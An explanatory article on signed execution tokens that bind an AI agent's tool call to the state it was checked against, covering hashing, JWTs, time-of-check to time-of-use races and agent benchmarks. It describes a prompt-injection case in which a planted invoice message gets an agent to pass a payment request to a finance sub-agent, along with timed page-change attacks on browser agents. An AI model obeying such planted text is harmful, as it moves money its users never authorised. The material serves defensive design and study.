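# Signed execution tokens for AI agents: tying a tool call to the state it was checked against

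## Tool calls, hashes and signed tokens

A signed execution token is a short-lived digital permit for a single action by an AI agent. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that can act on its output, such as by looking up records, sending messages or moving money. To request an action, the model outputs a tool call, which consists of a tool name and arguments. A trusted program checks the call, and other software runs it later. The facts behind the approval can change in between. The token records the exact call the program approved and a fingerprint of the facts that justified the approval, so the software running the call can reject it if either no longer matches.

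The components are older than AI agents, but combining them this way is new. Most of the published designs are preprints from 2025 and 2026 whose authors tested their own work. Meanwhile, the number of things agents can do keeps growing. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. A rising share of those tools perform actions.

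### From model to validator to executor

A language model cannot pay anyone. It produces text, and a host program (the software that runs the model) decides what to do with that text. In the plainest set-up the host shows the model descriptions of the available tools, the model writes a structured call, the host runs it, and the result goes back to the model as input for its next step. An execution token breaks the middle of that loop into separate jobs:

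1. The model writes a call. Its tool name and arguments, exactly as software will execute them, are the payload.
2. The validator, a trusted component, reads the relevant state, checks the call against policy, and either refuses or issues a signed token.
3. The executor, a second trusted component, receives the call and the token, verifies the token, and then performs the call or refuses.

*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026) separates decision from enforcement for agents that change computing infrastructure, as access-control systems do with a policy decision point and a policy enforcement point. One component admits a proposal and signs a certificate for it, and a separate broker executes the proposal only after verifying the signature. The paper states that this guarantee assumes the infrastructure accepts changes only from the broker. A companion design, *Sovereign Execution Broker*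 (2026), therefore gives agents no standing credentials. This matters more than any cryptography, because an agent with its own credentials could bypass the broker and make changes without a certificate.

The model is treated as untrusted because its tool calls are unreliable. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a specification for opening an application's tools to agents through a server-side gateway, describes agents as "probabilistic callers". An agent may pick the wrong tool, pass the wrong arguments to the right tool, or retry a call that already went through. It may also fall for prompt injection, where someone plants text in material the model will read and the model follows it as an instruction.

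Surapani and colleagues describe such a case. A user asks an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the original task was read-only. Every identity check succeeds, and the payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. Security researchers call the general problem the confused deputy problem, in which someone without the authority to do something tricks a program that has it into doing it.

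Surapani and colleagues acknowledge that better training reduces how often models propose such things, but it doesn't eliminate bad proposals. They assume that models are unreliable rather than malicious, and that the authorization system should examine a model's output rather than treat it as authorization. This still requires trusting the components that do the checking. Zhu and colleagues offer no protection against a malicious administrator who controls the gateway, and a corrupt validator would also defeat an execution token.

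### An invoice to pay

Suppose an agent handles a company's bills and proposes this call:

```json
{
  "tool": "pay_invoice",
  "arguments": { "invoice": "INV-17", "vendor": "V-3", "amount": 400 }
}
```

The validator looks up the record, which reads:

```json
{
  "vendor_status": "active",
  "invoice_status": "unpaid",
  "balance": 900,
  "last_viewed": "2026-10-07T11:58:00Z"
}
```

Company policy allows the payment if the vendor is active, the invoice is unpaid and the balance is at least 400. This explicit test is the safety condition. The record passes, and the validator approves the call at noon. Before the executor runs the call a few minutes later, another payment may reduce the balance to 300, or a clerk may open the record and so change its last-viewed time. Both are state drift, meaning any change in the state between the check and the action, but only the lower balance makes the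 payment wrong.

When the call arrives, the executor must check that it is the call the validator approved, that the approval came from the validator, and that the record still supports the approval. The executor can do much of this checking with hashes and signatures, which serve different purposes.

### Hashes, authentication codes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns data of almost any length into a short string of fixed length, the digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest. The *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), specifies SHA-256. The standard describes such functions as secure because it is computationally infeasible to find a message that produces a given digest, or to find two different messages that produce the same one. Any change to the message will, with very high probability,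 change the digest. Editing the amount in a payload from 400 to 4,000 changes the digest, but so does adding a space, which is why systems put the data into one fixed form before hashing it (canonicalization).

Computing a hash requires no secret, so anyone who has the data can compute the digest and check it. For the same reason, a digest doesn't show who produced it. An agent that changed 400 to 4,000 could compute a new digest for the altered call and send both, and they would match.

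A message authentication code (MAC) fixes this by mixing in a secret key. The sender computes a short tag from the key and the message, and the receiver, who holds the same key, computes the tag again and compares. The usual construction is HMAC, which Sönmez Turan and Brandão (2024), in *Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)*, a NIST draft, define as

$$\mathrm{HMAC}(K, M) = H\big((K_0 \oplus \mathrm{opad}) \,\|\, H((K_0 \oplus \mathrm{ipad}) \,\|\, M)\big)$$

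$H$ is the hash function, $M$ is the message, and $K_0$ is the secret key $K$ adjusted to the hash function's block size (512 bits for SHA-256). The symbol $\oplus$ is bitwise exclusive-or, $\|$ joins two strings, and ipad and opad are the bytes 0x36 and 0x5C, each repeated to fill a block. HMAC hashes the message together with one variant of the key, then hashes the result with a second variant.

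Checking a MAC takes the same key as making one, so anyone who can check a MAC can also make one. If the validator and the executor share a key, a valid tag assures the executor that the approval came from the validator, provided nobody else has the key. The tag gives an outside auditor much less assurance, because the executor could have made it. Sönmez Turan and Brandão state generally that the assurance a MAC provides does not transfer to third parties.

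A digital signature uses two keys, a private key that the signer keeps and a matching public key that the signer publishes. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the signer typically hashes the message and feeds the digest and the private key to the signing algorithm. Only the holder of the private key can create the signature, but anyone with the public key can verify it. The recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence of who signed, a property called non-repudiation.

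For execution tokens, the difference between a MAC and a signature matters once there are several executors. If ten executors share one MAC key with the validator, a thief who steals the key from any one of them can forge approvals that the other nine will accept. If the validator signs with a private key instead, the executors hold only the public key, which can't be used to forge approvals. A signature does not protect an executor that the thief has broken into, because that machine can already make payments and the thief can have it skip the verification. The scheme also depends on the validator's private key staying secret. NIST warns that conforming to its standard does not make a particular implementation secure, let alone the system around it.

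### The JSON Web Token

One convenient way to package an approval with its signature is a JSON Web Token (JWT), which Jones, Bradley and Sakimura (2015) specified in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, the internet standard RFC 7519. A signed JWT is one line of text with three parts separated by full stops. The first is a header that names the algorithm, the second holds the claims, which are name and value pairs, and the third is a signature or a MAC computed over the first two. Changing a character in either of the first two parts makes verification fail.

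For the invoice, the header could be `{"alg":"ES256","typ":"JWT"}`, where ES256 stands for a signature algorithm based on elliptic curves together with SHA-256. The claims could be:

```json
{
  "iss": "payments-validator",
  "aud": "payments-executor",
  "iat": 1791374400,
  "exp": 1791374700,
  "jti": "0b9d6c52-7e1f-4c38-9a54-2f6e8d10b7a3",
  "payload_hash": "SHA-256 digest of the tool name and arguments",
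  "state_hash": "SHA-256 digest of the checked fields"
}
```

The first five names come from the standard:

- `iss` is the issuer, in this case the validator.
- `aud` is the audience, the intended recipient. An executor that does not find itself there must reject the token, so an approval meant for the payments system is useless at the payroll system.
- `iat` is the time of issue, in seconds since the start of 1970. The value above is noon UTC on 7 October 2026.
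- `exp` is the expiry time, five minutes later. From that moment on, the executor must not accept the token. The standard permits some leeway for clocks that disagree, usually no more than a few minutes, which hardly matters for a day-long login but could turn a five-minute approval into an eight-minute one.
- `jti` is an identifier unique to this token. It can help prevent replay, where someone presents the same token again, but only if the executor keeps track of the identifiers it has already accepted.

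All five are optional under the standard, so a design for execution tokens has to make them compulsory itself.

The last two names, `payload_hash` and `state_hash`, are private claims, which the issuer and the recipient agree on between themselves. Unless an application requires otherwise, the standard requires software to ignore claims it does not understand. An off-the-shelf JWT library will therefore verify the signature, check the expiry time and report a valid token without checking either hash. The executor needs its own code for the hash comparisons that make this an execution token.

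The standard also defines an unsecured JWT, whose header sets the algorithm to `none` and whose signature is empty, and requires conforming software to support it. An executor that takes the algorithm from the incoming token's header could accept an approval that nobody signed. Jones and colleagues leave the choice of acceptable algorithms to the application and advise rejecting tokens that use any other, so the executor should have a fixed list of algorithms that excludes `none`.

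Signing a JWT makes changes to it detectable but does not keep its contents secret. The text looks scrambled because the format writes each part in base64url, an encoding that makes data safe to put in a web address and that anyone can reverse without a key. The example token in the standard contains the characters `eyJpc3MiOiJqb2Ui`, which decode to `{"iss":"joe"`. If the invoice token passes through the agent, then the agent, any service in between and anyone with access to the agent's logs can read every claim.

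Jones and colleagues suggest encrypting the token or sending it only over encrypted connections, and they say the simplest remedy is to leave the sensitive data out. Including a hash instead of the record helps, but less than it seems to, because someone who knows which fields were hashed, and all their values except the balance, can hash every plausible balance until one matches.

### What an execution token adds to an access token

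Most online services already use access tokens, commonly under OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a person give an application limited access to an account. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) extends that system so that a credential identifies the agent, the user it acts for and the scope of its permissions. Such a token establishes that the agent may use the payment tool, but it would be equally valid for paying INV-17, for paying it a second time, and for paying it after the vendor's account closed. Surapani and colleagues observe that ordinary scopes such as `email.send` don't specify even the recipient, though an OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can add details of a specific transaction. An execution token permits one exact call and ties that permission to the state that made the call acceptable. The access token is still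 needed because someone has to decide whether the agent may make payments at all.

The pattern has no agreed name, which makes the literature harder to search. Zhu and colleagues call the part that covers the state a "state witness" and use a separate hash for the payload. The two Sovereign papers use "certificate", while *PACE* (2026), a design that rejects approvals naming an out-of-date version of the state, uses both "certificate" and "token". Surapani and colleagues describe "Invocation-Bound Capability Tokens", where a capability is a reference that itself carries the authority to act. In *Sovereign Execution Broker*, "nonce" means only a single-use value inside the certificate.

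Some related designs use similar vocabulary but bind different things. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) uses "execution binding" for a check that the request leaving the browser has the recipient and amount a person approved. The check covers the payload but not the account balance. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) studies AP2, a protocol for payments by agents in which the signed permission is called a "mandate". It ties each mandate to a SHA-256 hash of the task, the agent, the merchant and the permitted scope. Operators can add other items, but with only those four, a mandate would still pass if the balance dropped from 900 to 300, because none of them would change.

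## How state changes between reading and acting

Paying invoice INV-17 takes several steps, and the record can change between any two of them. Suppose the payment goes like this:

1. At 11:58 the agent reads the record.
2. At 11:59 the model proposes the payment.
3. At 12:00 the validator reads the record for itself, applies the policy and issues the token.
4. At 12:03 a manager approves the payment. Many systems skip this step.
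5. At 12:04 the executor verifies the token and starts the payment.
6. A fraction of a second later the effect becomes durable, meaning that the database has committed the payment and a crash will no longer undo it.

Five gaps separate these moments. They need names, because a token helps with some of them and not with others.

| Gap | From | To | Can the token reveal a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
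| Planning gap | agent's reading | model's proposal | No, the token does not exist yet |
| Submission gap | model's proposal | validation | No, the token does not exist yet |
| Approval gap | validation | manager's approval | Yes, if the executor reads the record again |
| Delivery gap | manager's approval | executor's check | Yes, if the executor reads the record again |
| Commit gap | executor's check | durable effect | No, the comparison is already over |

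Signing a description of a record does not stop the record from changing, so a token issued at noon leaves the approval, delivery and commit gaps open. The executor can detect changes made in the approval and delivery gaps by reading the record again at 12:04 and comparing it with the state hash. The commit gap starts when that comparison ends, so closing it requires a storage system that can check and write in a single step.

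*Sovereign Execution Broker* gives examples from computing infrastructure. After the certificate is issued, another process may change the firewall rules, rotate the access keys or decommission the machine the certificate refers to. *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026) makes a related point about long-running business cases. If a control layer evaluates a case only once, at approval, and doesn't store the facts it used, there is nothing to compare the case with later.

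The planning and submission gaps end before the validator issues a token. If the validator reads the record itself at noon, a balance that fell to 300 at 11:59 fails the policy and no token is issued. If it accepts the agent's copy of the record instead, it misses changes during both gaps and signs a token based on an old reading. But the validator checks only the policy, and the model may have had other reasons for the call. Suppose it chose INV-17 because a more urgent invoice from the same vendor was in dispute at 11:58, and the dispute ended a minute later. The policy still passes, the validator signs, and the company pays the less urgent bill first. No token can prevent this, because the validator never received the model's reason.

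Models are not good at noticing such changes on their own. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, built 40 question-answering tasks around files. In each task, the agent read a file containing a false fact, and the test program then immediately restored the true fact, leaving the agent with an outdated copy. Without the change, all three models tested answered all 40 questions correctly. With it, Claude Sonnet 5 got 20 right, GLM 5.2 got 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 24. A bare alert that the file had changed raised the scores to 26, 23 and 31. All three got back to 40 only when the researchers' software updated the old text in the model's context, or removed it and made the agent read the file again. The change always came right after the relevant reading, so the scores don't measure how often readings go stale in practice.

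### An old flaw with longer gaps

Security researchers call this kind of flaw time-of-check to time-of-use, or TOCTOU. The usual reference is Bishop and Dilger's *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (1996), on UNIX programs that refer to an object twice by name when the name can come to refer to a different object in between. They proposed a method for finding possible cases and found a previously unknown one.

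In the textbook case, a program with special privileges checks that a user may open a certain file path, then opens that path. Between the two steps, the user replaces the file with a link to one they have no right to read, so the same path now leads to a different file.

The attack is older than the 1996 paper. Wei and Pu, in *File-based Race Condition Attacks on Multiprocessors Are Practical Threat*, a technical report from around 2006, wrote that people had known of it for 30 years. They explained that few people worried about it because the attacker's process had to run at just the right instant. Against the text editor vi, the attack worked only a few times in a hundred for files smaller than a megabyte. Wei and Pu argued that on multiprocessor machines, success depended much less on luck.

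An attacker needs much less luck with agents. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, timed an agent that looks at screenshots of a desktop and controls the mouse. Over ten tasks, the delay from screenshot to click averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23. Xu cites a similar range, 4.18 to 15.43 seconds, for agents on Android phones. Nearly all of that time is spent waiting for the model, and these agents had no validator or manager, which would add to the delay.

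### Altered calls, ordinary drift and hostile drift

Drift can make a call wrong even when its payload has not changed. The payload hash reveals an altered call, but with drift the hash still matches and the signature still verifies.

An unchanged call can have a different effect if the object it names has changed. The invoice payload identifies the vendor as `V-3`. If someone edits the bank details stored under V-3 after validation, the executor will run exactly the call that the validator approved and send the money to a different account. Mouse clicks are worse because a click at a given screen position has no fixed meaning. Binding the payload therefore protects the agent's request but not the objects it refers to.

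Most drift comes from ordinary activity, such as colleagues editing records, scheduled jobs running, and other agents working through the same queue. An attacker can cause the same changes deliberately, often without breaking into anything. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker with an ordinary account who submits only harmless content and controls only the timing, for instance by delaying an approval request until another session has changed the file it concerns.

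The executor can compare hashes without identifying whether an attacker caused the drift. A change is more likely to fall between reading and acting if an attacker can time it, because ordinary changes happen then only by chance.

### The arithmetic of delay

For ordinary changes the odds are easy to estimate. Let $r$ be the average number of relevant changes per hour and $T$ the delay in hours, and cut the delay into $n$ short slices. Each slice contains a change with probability of about $rT/n$, so the chance that every slice is free of changes is about $(1 - rT/n)^n$, which approaches $e^{-rT}$ as the slices get shorter. The chance of at least one change is then

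$$P = 1 - e^{-rT}$$

With two relevant changes an hour, this gives:

| Delay | Example | Chance of a change |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 seconds | average screenshot-to-click delay | 0.4% |
| 30 seconds | automatic validation and a short queue | 1.7% |
| 5 minutes | full lifetime of the invoice token | 15% |
| 10 minutes | a manager who answers promptly | 28% |
| 8 hours | approval left overnight | over 99.99% |

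When $rT$ is small, the chance is roughly $rT$, so halving the delay halves the risk. Small chances still add up over many calls. A company that makes 1,000 payments a day with a 30-second delay should expect about 17 of them to run against a changed record. The risk also grows with the number of records an approval depends on, because their rates add. If an approval depends on ten separate records, each changing twice an hour, the combined rate is 20 an hour and the risk over 30 seconds rises from 1.7% to 15%.

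The risk depends on which changes are relevant. If only one change in fifty would make the safety condition false, the relevant rate drops to 0.04 an hour. The chance of such a change is then 0.7% over 10 minutes, rather than 28%, and 27% over 8 hours. An executor that refuses after any change will still refuse at the higher rate.

The formula also assumes that changes arrive independently and at a steady rate, but real changes bunch together. If payments fall at random times, bunching makes the formula overestimate the risk, because several changes land in the same gap and spoil only one payment. But payments probably don't fall at random times, because the end of the month brings both more invoices and more clerks editing records. In that case, the formula should use the rate of changes during the busy hours.

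Giving tokens a short life does not rule out these changes. At two changes an hour, the five-minute invoice token still has a 15% chance of going out of date before it expires. Zhang and colleagues argue that no fixed timeout can replace comparing the state, since a short one leaves no time for careful human review and a long one lets rapid edits through.

None of these figures apply to an attacker who can see when the gap opens, or guess.

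### TOCTOU-Bench

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, ran what they describe as the first study of the flaw in agents built on language models. They started from AgentDojo, an existing set of 97 simulated tasks in banking, Slack, travel booking and office work. They dropped the tasks about prompt injection and those that needed only one tool call, since the flaw requires one call that reads something and a later one that relies on it. The remaining 66 tasks became TOCTOU-Bench. They checked each task's reference solution by hand and judged that 56 of the 66 contained such a pair. The agent ran on GPT-4o.

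They tried three countermeasures:

- **Prompt rewriting.** A model rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of vulnerable plans went from 55 to 53. Lilienthal and Hong suspect that the requests were already so explicit that the planner had little choice of tools.
- **State monitoring.** GPT-4o reads the descriptions of all the tools and marks the pairs that could form a risky check and use. A monitor then halts the agent when it is about to complete such a pair. This caught 25% of the vulnerable reference solutions, but only 14% of the vulnerable sequences that the agent actually planned.
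- **Tool fusing.** The system merges a risky pair into one tool, so the model no longer has to think between the two calls. In the Slack tasks this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of executed trajectories (complete runs of tool calls) containing the flaw fell from 12% to 8%.

That 12% is hard to reconcile with the hand labelling, in which 55 of 66 plans (83%) were vulnerable before rewriting. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The 12% may count only the trajectories the monitor flagged, which would fit the numbers, since a monitor that detects 14% of 55 vulnerable plans flags about eight, or 12% of 66. If so, the headline result is a drop from about eight flagged trajectories to about five, and neither figure includes most of the vulnerable ones.

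Despite its name, the monitor uses only tool descriptions and does not check state. It can flag a sequence that would be risky if the state changed, but it cannot detect whether the state did change. Comparing state hashes is a different method, so the 25% and 14% figures shouldn't be read as estimates of how well it would work.

Tool fusing is the most convincing of the three because, by the formula, making the gap 24 times shorter cuts the risk from ordinary drift to about a 24th. But another program can still write to the record during the remaining 0.07 seconds unless the storage system prevents it. Fusing also means the model can't read the first result before deciding on the second call. That would be fine for the invoice, because "balance is at least 400" is easy to write as code. The condition in a task like "reply if the message sounds urgent" would be harder to code.

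The benchmark shows that agents very often make plans that a change in state between reading and acting could spoil. Lilienthal and Hong labelled sequences and timed gaps, so their study doesn't show what happens when the state does change.

### Browser agents on changing pages

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, put that to the test with agents that operate a web browser. They built a benchmark, DynWeb, from nine artificial pages that change on a fixed schedule. They added five cases on real sites: rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon, live prices on Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, and a shared Google Sheet. The changes were of three kinds:

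- **Interface changes**, such as a subscription pop-up that covers the link the agent is about to click.
- **Data changes**, such as an air fare that rises from $500 to $700 after the user has told the agent to buy at $600 or less.
- **Expiring state**, such as a one-time password that runs out before the agent submits it.

Seven of the ten open-source agents tested failed all 14 cases. The other three (Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use) passed only the five interface cases. They select a page element by a reference to the element itself, so a pop-up in the same place doesn't receive the click, whereas agents that use screen coordinates click whatever is there.

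Stable references did not help in the air fare case because the purchase button was still the right one. All ten agents failed it. Of the 14 cases, this is the most similar to the invoice example, since the call and its target are the same but a number that justified the call has changed.

The proposed defence is a check just before each action. While the model plans, monitoring code in the browser records edits to the page and changes in the size of visible elements. If it records anything before the agent acts, the system cancels the action and alerts the user. Jiang and colleagues added this check to one of the ten agents, a sample application from OpenAI, and ran each of the 14 cases ten times. The agent failed every case at least once without the check and failed none with it. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per action. A system prompt warning the agent to be careful about page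 updates made no measurable difference.

The impressive drop from 100% to 0% is in wrong actions, and an agent that never acted would also score 0%. The evaluation reports failures and added delay, but not how many tasks the agent still finished. On a page with a rotating banner, the monitor may find a change nearly every time it checks. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless updates such as advertisement refreshes cause unnecessary pauses. In the expired password example, cancelling the action prevents a failed login attempt but leaves the login task unfinished.

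The check also leaves a window of about 0.13 seconds before the action lands, because browsers offer no way to test a page and click on it in one step. To see whether an attacker could hit that window, Jiang and colleagues modelled planning time as equally likely to be anything between $a$ and $b$ seconds. An attacker who schedules one page change then hits a window of $w$ seconds with probability of at most

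$$\frac{w}{b-a}$$

Jiang and colleagues estimated that planning took between 10 and 15 seconds. Setting $w$ to 0.13 gives a predicted success rate of 2.6%, or 26 hits in 1,000 tries. In 1,000 real trials, an attack timed for 13 seconds succeeded twice, and one at a random moment between 10 and 15 seconds succeeded three times. The measured risk was about a tenth of the prediction. They say that real planning times and windows vary more than the model assumes, which may explain the difference. A 0.2% chance per attempt is low for a single visit to a page, but it matters more for a popular site that thousands of agents visit every day, where an attacker could try each time at no cost.

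A check can also fail by comparing the wrong thing. On desktops, Xu compared screenshots and the list of open windows just before each click. This stopped all 180 attacks that put a new window or notification on the screen, with no false alarms. It stopped almost none of the attacks that laid an invisible layer over a web page. Those attacks changed only where the form would go when the agent pressed the button, so the screenshots before and after were identical.

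### An approval that waited too long

The browser and desktop studies cover the seconds when a model is thinking. Zhang and colleagues tested the approval gap, using software that queues an agent's actions for approval. One session read a file and queued a change to it. A second session then got its own change approved and wrote a newer version. When the system released the first session's approval, the software checked the requester, the file, the type of operation and the version of the permissions, and found them all in order. It did not check which version of the file was current, so the old change overwrote the new one.

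This happened in the only live run that got as far as releasing a valid approval for a file that had since changed. Zhang and colleagues also simulated 4,000 cases with different timings. Software without a version check overwrote newer work in all 1,000 cases where the approval came late. In another 1,000 cases, the two writes raced, and the software overwrote newer work in the 502 where the other session's write landed first. The researchers say these simulations do not establish how common the problem is in practice.

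### How often it happens in practice

The same limit applies to the other experiments described so far. In most of them, the researchers made the change themselves between the agent's reading and its action. The five real sites in the browser study changed on their own, but Jiang and colleagues chose them for that reason. The results suggest that an agent without a check will usually act wrongly if something relevant has changed since it read the state. How often that happens in deployment depends on how quickly real systems change and how much time passes between reading and acting, and none of these studies measured both. Little research has focused on this flaw. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviewed 39 papers on the security of what agents execute, and only two were mainly about it.

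The best field data come from programming. A coding agent reads a version of the code, writes a change, and submits it as a pull request, a proposal that waits for someone to merge it. The code may change in the meantime, and if those changes overlap with the agent's, the version-control system Git reports a conflict. Ogenrwot and Businge (*AgenticFlict*, 2026) replayed the merge for 107,026 agent pull requests on the code-hosting site GitHub and found conflicts in 27.67%.

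That figure is too high for agents in general, because the sample leaves out pull requests that people had already merged, which presumably conflicted less. The full collection held 932,791 pull requests. If the only ones with conflicts were the 29,609 that Ogenrwot and Businge found, the rate would be about 3%, so the true rate is probably between 3% and 28%.

Agents also interfere with each other. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, found that 40.2% of the 2,807 repositories they examined had at least two agent pull requests open at the same time. They took one such pair from each of several hundred repositories and tried to merge the two. Conflicts occurred in 19.8% of pairs from the same kind of agent and 41.7% of pairs from different kinds. These figures exclude edits that merge cleanly but break the program, because Git detects only overlapping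 text. These studies show that ordinary drift is common where several agents share a workspace. Their findings can't be applied to payments, because a pull request can wait for days and Git checks for overlaps before anything takes effect.

Documented incidents are rarer. Rashidi points to CVE-2025-59536, a flaw in the coding agent Claude Code. Versions before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user had answered whether they trusted it. Rashidi describes this as the same kind of race, although here the action came before the check rather than after a check that had gone out of date. The vendor has fixed the flaw, and the review presents it as a disclosed vulnerability without describing any attack that used it.

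The clearest case of real damage is the October 2025 failure of Amazon's DynamoDB database service in its Northern Virginia region, which involved no AI agent. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) dates the whole event from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October to 2:20 p.m. the next day. InfoQ (2025) quotes the company as identifying a latent race condition in the system that manages the service's DNS records, which tell other computers where to find it. In a more detailed reconstruction on a personal blog, *Technical Autopsy of the AWS US EAST 1 Internal DNS Resolution Failure*, mohitmishra786 writes that two copies of the same program were applying DNS plans independently. One relied on an out-of-date check that its plan was the newer one and overwrote a more recent plan. A clean-up process then deleted the old plan, which left the service's address with no entries.

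## Tying a token to one exact tool call

A payload hash lets the executor detect that an approved payment of 400 has become 4,000. The validator and the executor must encode the call as exactly the same bytes, or an unchanged call will also fail the check.

### One fixed way to write a call

Here are two versions of the invoice call:

```
{"tool":"pay_invoice","arguments":{"invoice":"INV-17","vendor":"V-3","amount":400}}
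{"arguments": {"amount": 4e2, "vendor": "V-3", "invoice": "INV-17"}, "tool": "pay_invoice"}
```

Two JSON texts can describe the same tool call with different bytes. The order of names in a JSON object has no meaning, and `4e2` is another way to write 400. But different bytes produce different SHA-256 digests, so an executor that hashed the text as it arrived would refuse a legitimate payment if a library had reordered the fields.

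Software between the model and the executor routinely changes how a tool call is formatted. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting the Response Path*, studied agents that reach their model through a relay, a service that forwards traffic to the model's provider. Relays reorder fields, change whitespace and reassemble streamed text, so a signature over the raw bytes would fail on legitimate calls. Luo and colleagues instead have the provider sign only the identifier, name and arguments of every tool call, in order, plus the reason the model stopped. In their tests, this method rejected every response that had been tampered with and no legitimate one. The validator still has to approve each call, because the provider's signature shows only that the model wrote it, and a model can write a bad call without any tampering.

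The usual way to get one fixed form is the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), which Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman published in 2020 as RFC 8785. It removes whitespace between elements, sorts the names in every object, writes each number the way JavaScript would print it and escapes characters in strings by a fixed rule. Lists keep their order, because order in a list does carry meaning. Both versions of the invoice call come out as:

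```
{"arguments":{"amount":400,"invoice":"INV-17","vendor":"V-3"},"tool":"pay_invoice"}
```

If $P$ is the payload, its digest is

$$h = \mathrm{SHA256}(\mathrm{JCS}(P))$$

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) uses this construction for human approvals of agent actions. In its scheme, the approver's phone signs a message encoded as a JSON object rather than as several strings joined end to end. Joining is risky because `ab` followed by `c` gives the same bytes as `a` followed by `bc`, so one signature could fit two different messages.

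Home-made canonicalization tends to introduce small errors. *Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2025), the draft specification of the Agentic JWT token format, requires RFC 8785 for hashing an agent's configuration, but its sample code uses Python's ordinary JSON writer with sorted keys. That writer puts a space after every comma and colon, and it writes 0.0 as `0.0` where RFC 8785 requires `0`. A programmer who follows the text and one who copies the sample will compute different hashes for the same agent. Kodathala and colleagues found a similar fault in a Microsoft toolkit, where three of five sample decimals would hash differently in a verifier written in another language. These mistakes block legitimate requests rather than letting altered ones through, which would be worse.

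JCS starts from an object that has already been parsed, and the JSON standard leaves some readings up to the parser. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, gave identical bytes to 17 configurations of parsers and validators and found that most pairs disagreed on some inputs. If the validator and the executor each parse the text, they may therefore get different calls from the same bytes, even though a hash of those bytes matches. They propose parsing each call once, dropping any field that the approved schema doesn't declare, and passing the parsed result to the executor, with cryptographic protection if it crosses a network. This stopped all 7,412 inputs they had crafted to cause a disagreement.

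### Issuing the token and checking the call

The validator puts $h$ in the `payload_hash` claim, beside the audience, the expiry time and the nonce (`jti`). It also adds `sub`, the JWT standard's name for the subject, which here identifies the agent. Then it signs the whole set with its private key. When a call and a token arrive, the executor does the following:

1. It verifies the signature with the validator's public key, using an algorithm from its own list.
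2. It checks that `aud` names this executor, that the expiry time has not passed, and that `sub` matches the agent that authenticated itself on this connection. A name that the agent merely typed into the request proves nothing.
3. It parses the call, and refuses if a name occurs twice or if the tool's schema doesn't declare one of the arguments.
4. It canonicalizes and hashes the parsed call and compares the result with `payload_hash`.
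5. It marks the nonce as used, so that the same token can't pay the invoice twice.
6. It runs the parsed call that it has just hashed. It doesn't go back to the original text.

If the amount has been changed to 4,000, the canonical text contains `"amount":4000`, the digest no longer matches, and the executor refuses at step 4. Whoever changed the amount could put the new digest into the token, but then the signature check would fail at step 1. They could also request a new token, but the validator would refuse because the balance is only 900.

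Another approach is for the gateway to store the approved call and give the agent only an identifier. Agent Step-Up (ASU), a gateway built by Kodathala and colleagues, does this. When the agent sends back the identifier, ASU runs the stored copy. If the agent sends the arguments again and their digest differs, ASU returns an `effect_mismatch` error and runs nothing. This works when the gateway itself performs the action. If a separate system performs it, ASU can issue a short-lived token containing the digest, audience, expiry time and a nonce for that system to check.

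Popular agent frameworks often do neither. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten and could test eight approval mechanisms for whether a call's arguments could change after approval. Three kept the arguments fixed, one blocked changes made when the run resumed but not changes made directly in its database, and four let the arguments change. In LangGraph, for example, a paused run executes whatever arguments are stored in it when the approval arrives. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes similar behaviour in LangChain, whose approval component matches approvals to waiting calls by their position in the list, and in OpenHands, which runs every waiting action once the user confirms. The OpenAI Agents SDK did better in both papers because it ties each decision to a call identifier and a fingerprint of the arguments.

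### When identical text has a different effect

Canonicalization gives different texts of one call the same digest. The opposite problem, where the text stays the same but its effect changes, is harder. This happens when someone edits the bank details behind V-3, or when a call to a software installer specifies `"version": "latest"`. If the newest version is 2.4.1 when the validator approves the call and someone publishes 2.4.2 two minutes later, the digest will still match and the executor will install code that nobody checked.

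Leaving a detail out of the call can be just as harmful. The invoice call doesn't name a currency. If the executor fills one in from a setting, and an administrator changes that setting from dollars to euros at 12:02, the company will pay 400 euros.

| In the call | What can change after approval | What to hash instead |
|---|---|---|
| A relative file path | The folder it starts from, or a link along the way | The full path with links resolved, and a digest of the file if its contents matter |
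| `latest` | The version it refers to | The exact version and a digest of the package |
| No currency | The executor's default | The currency, written out |
| `run deploy.sh` | The contents of the script | A digest of the script |
| `V-3` | The bank details stored under it | The account number, or a version number for the vendor's record |

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* examines 17 security advisories about vulnerabilities, all since fixed, that let a product carry out a lasting effect outside what an approval or policy allowed. In five of them, an approval stayed in force after a change to a script, a symbolic link, a configuration entry, a policy, or PATH, the list of folders where a computer looks for programs. In the other twelve, the product did more than the approval covered even though nothing had changed. The selection rules left out several other kinds of approval failure,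 so five in 17 is not an estimate of how common the problem is.

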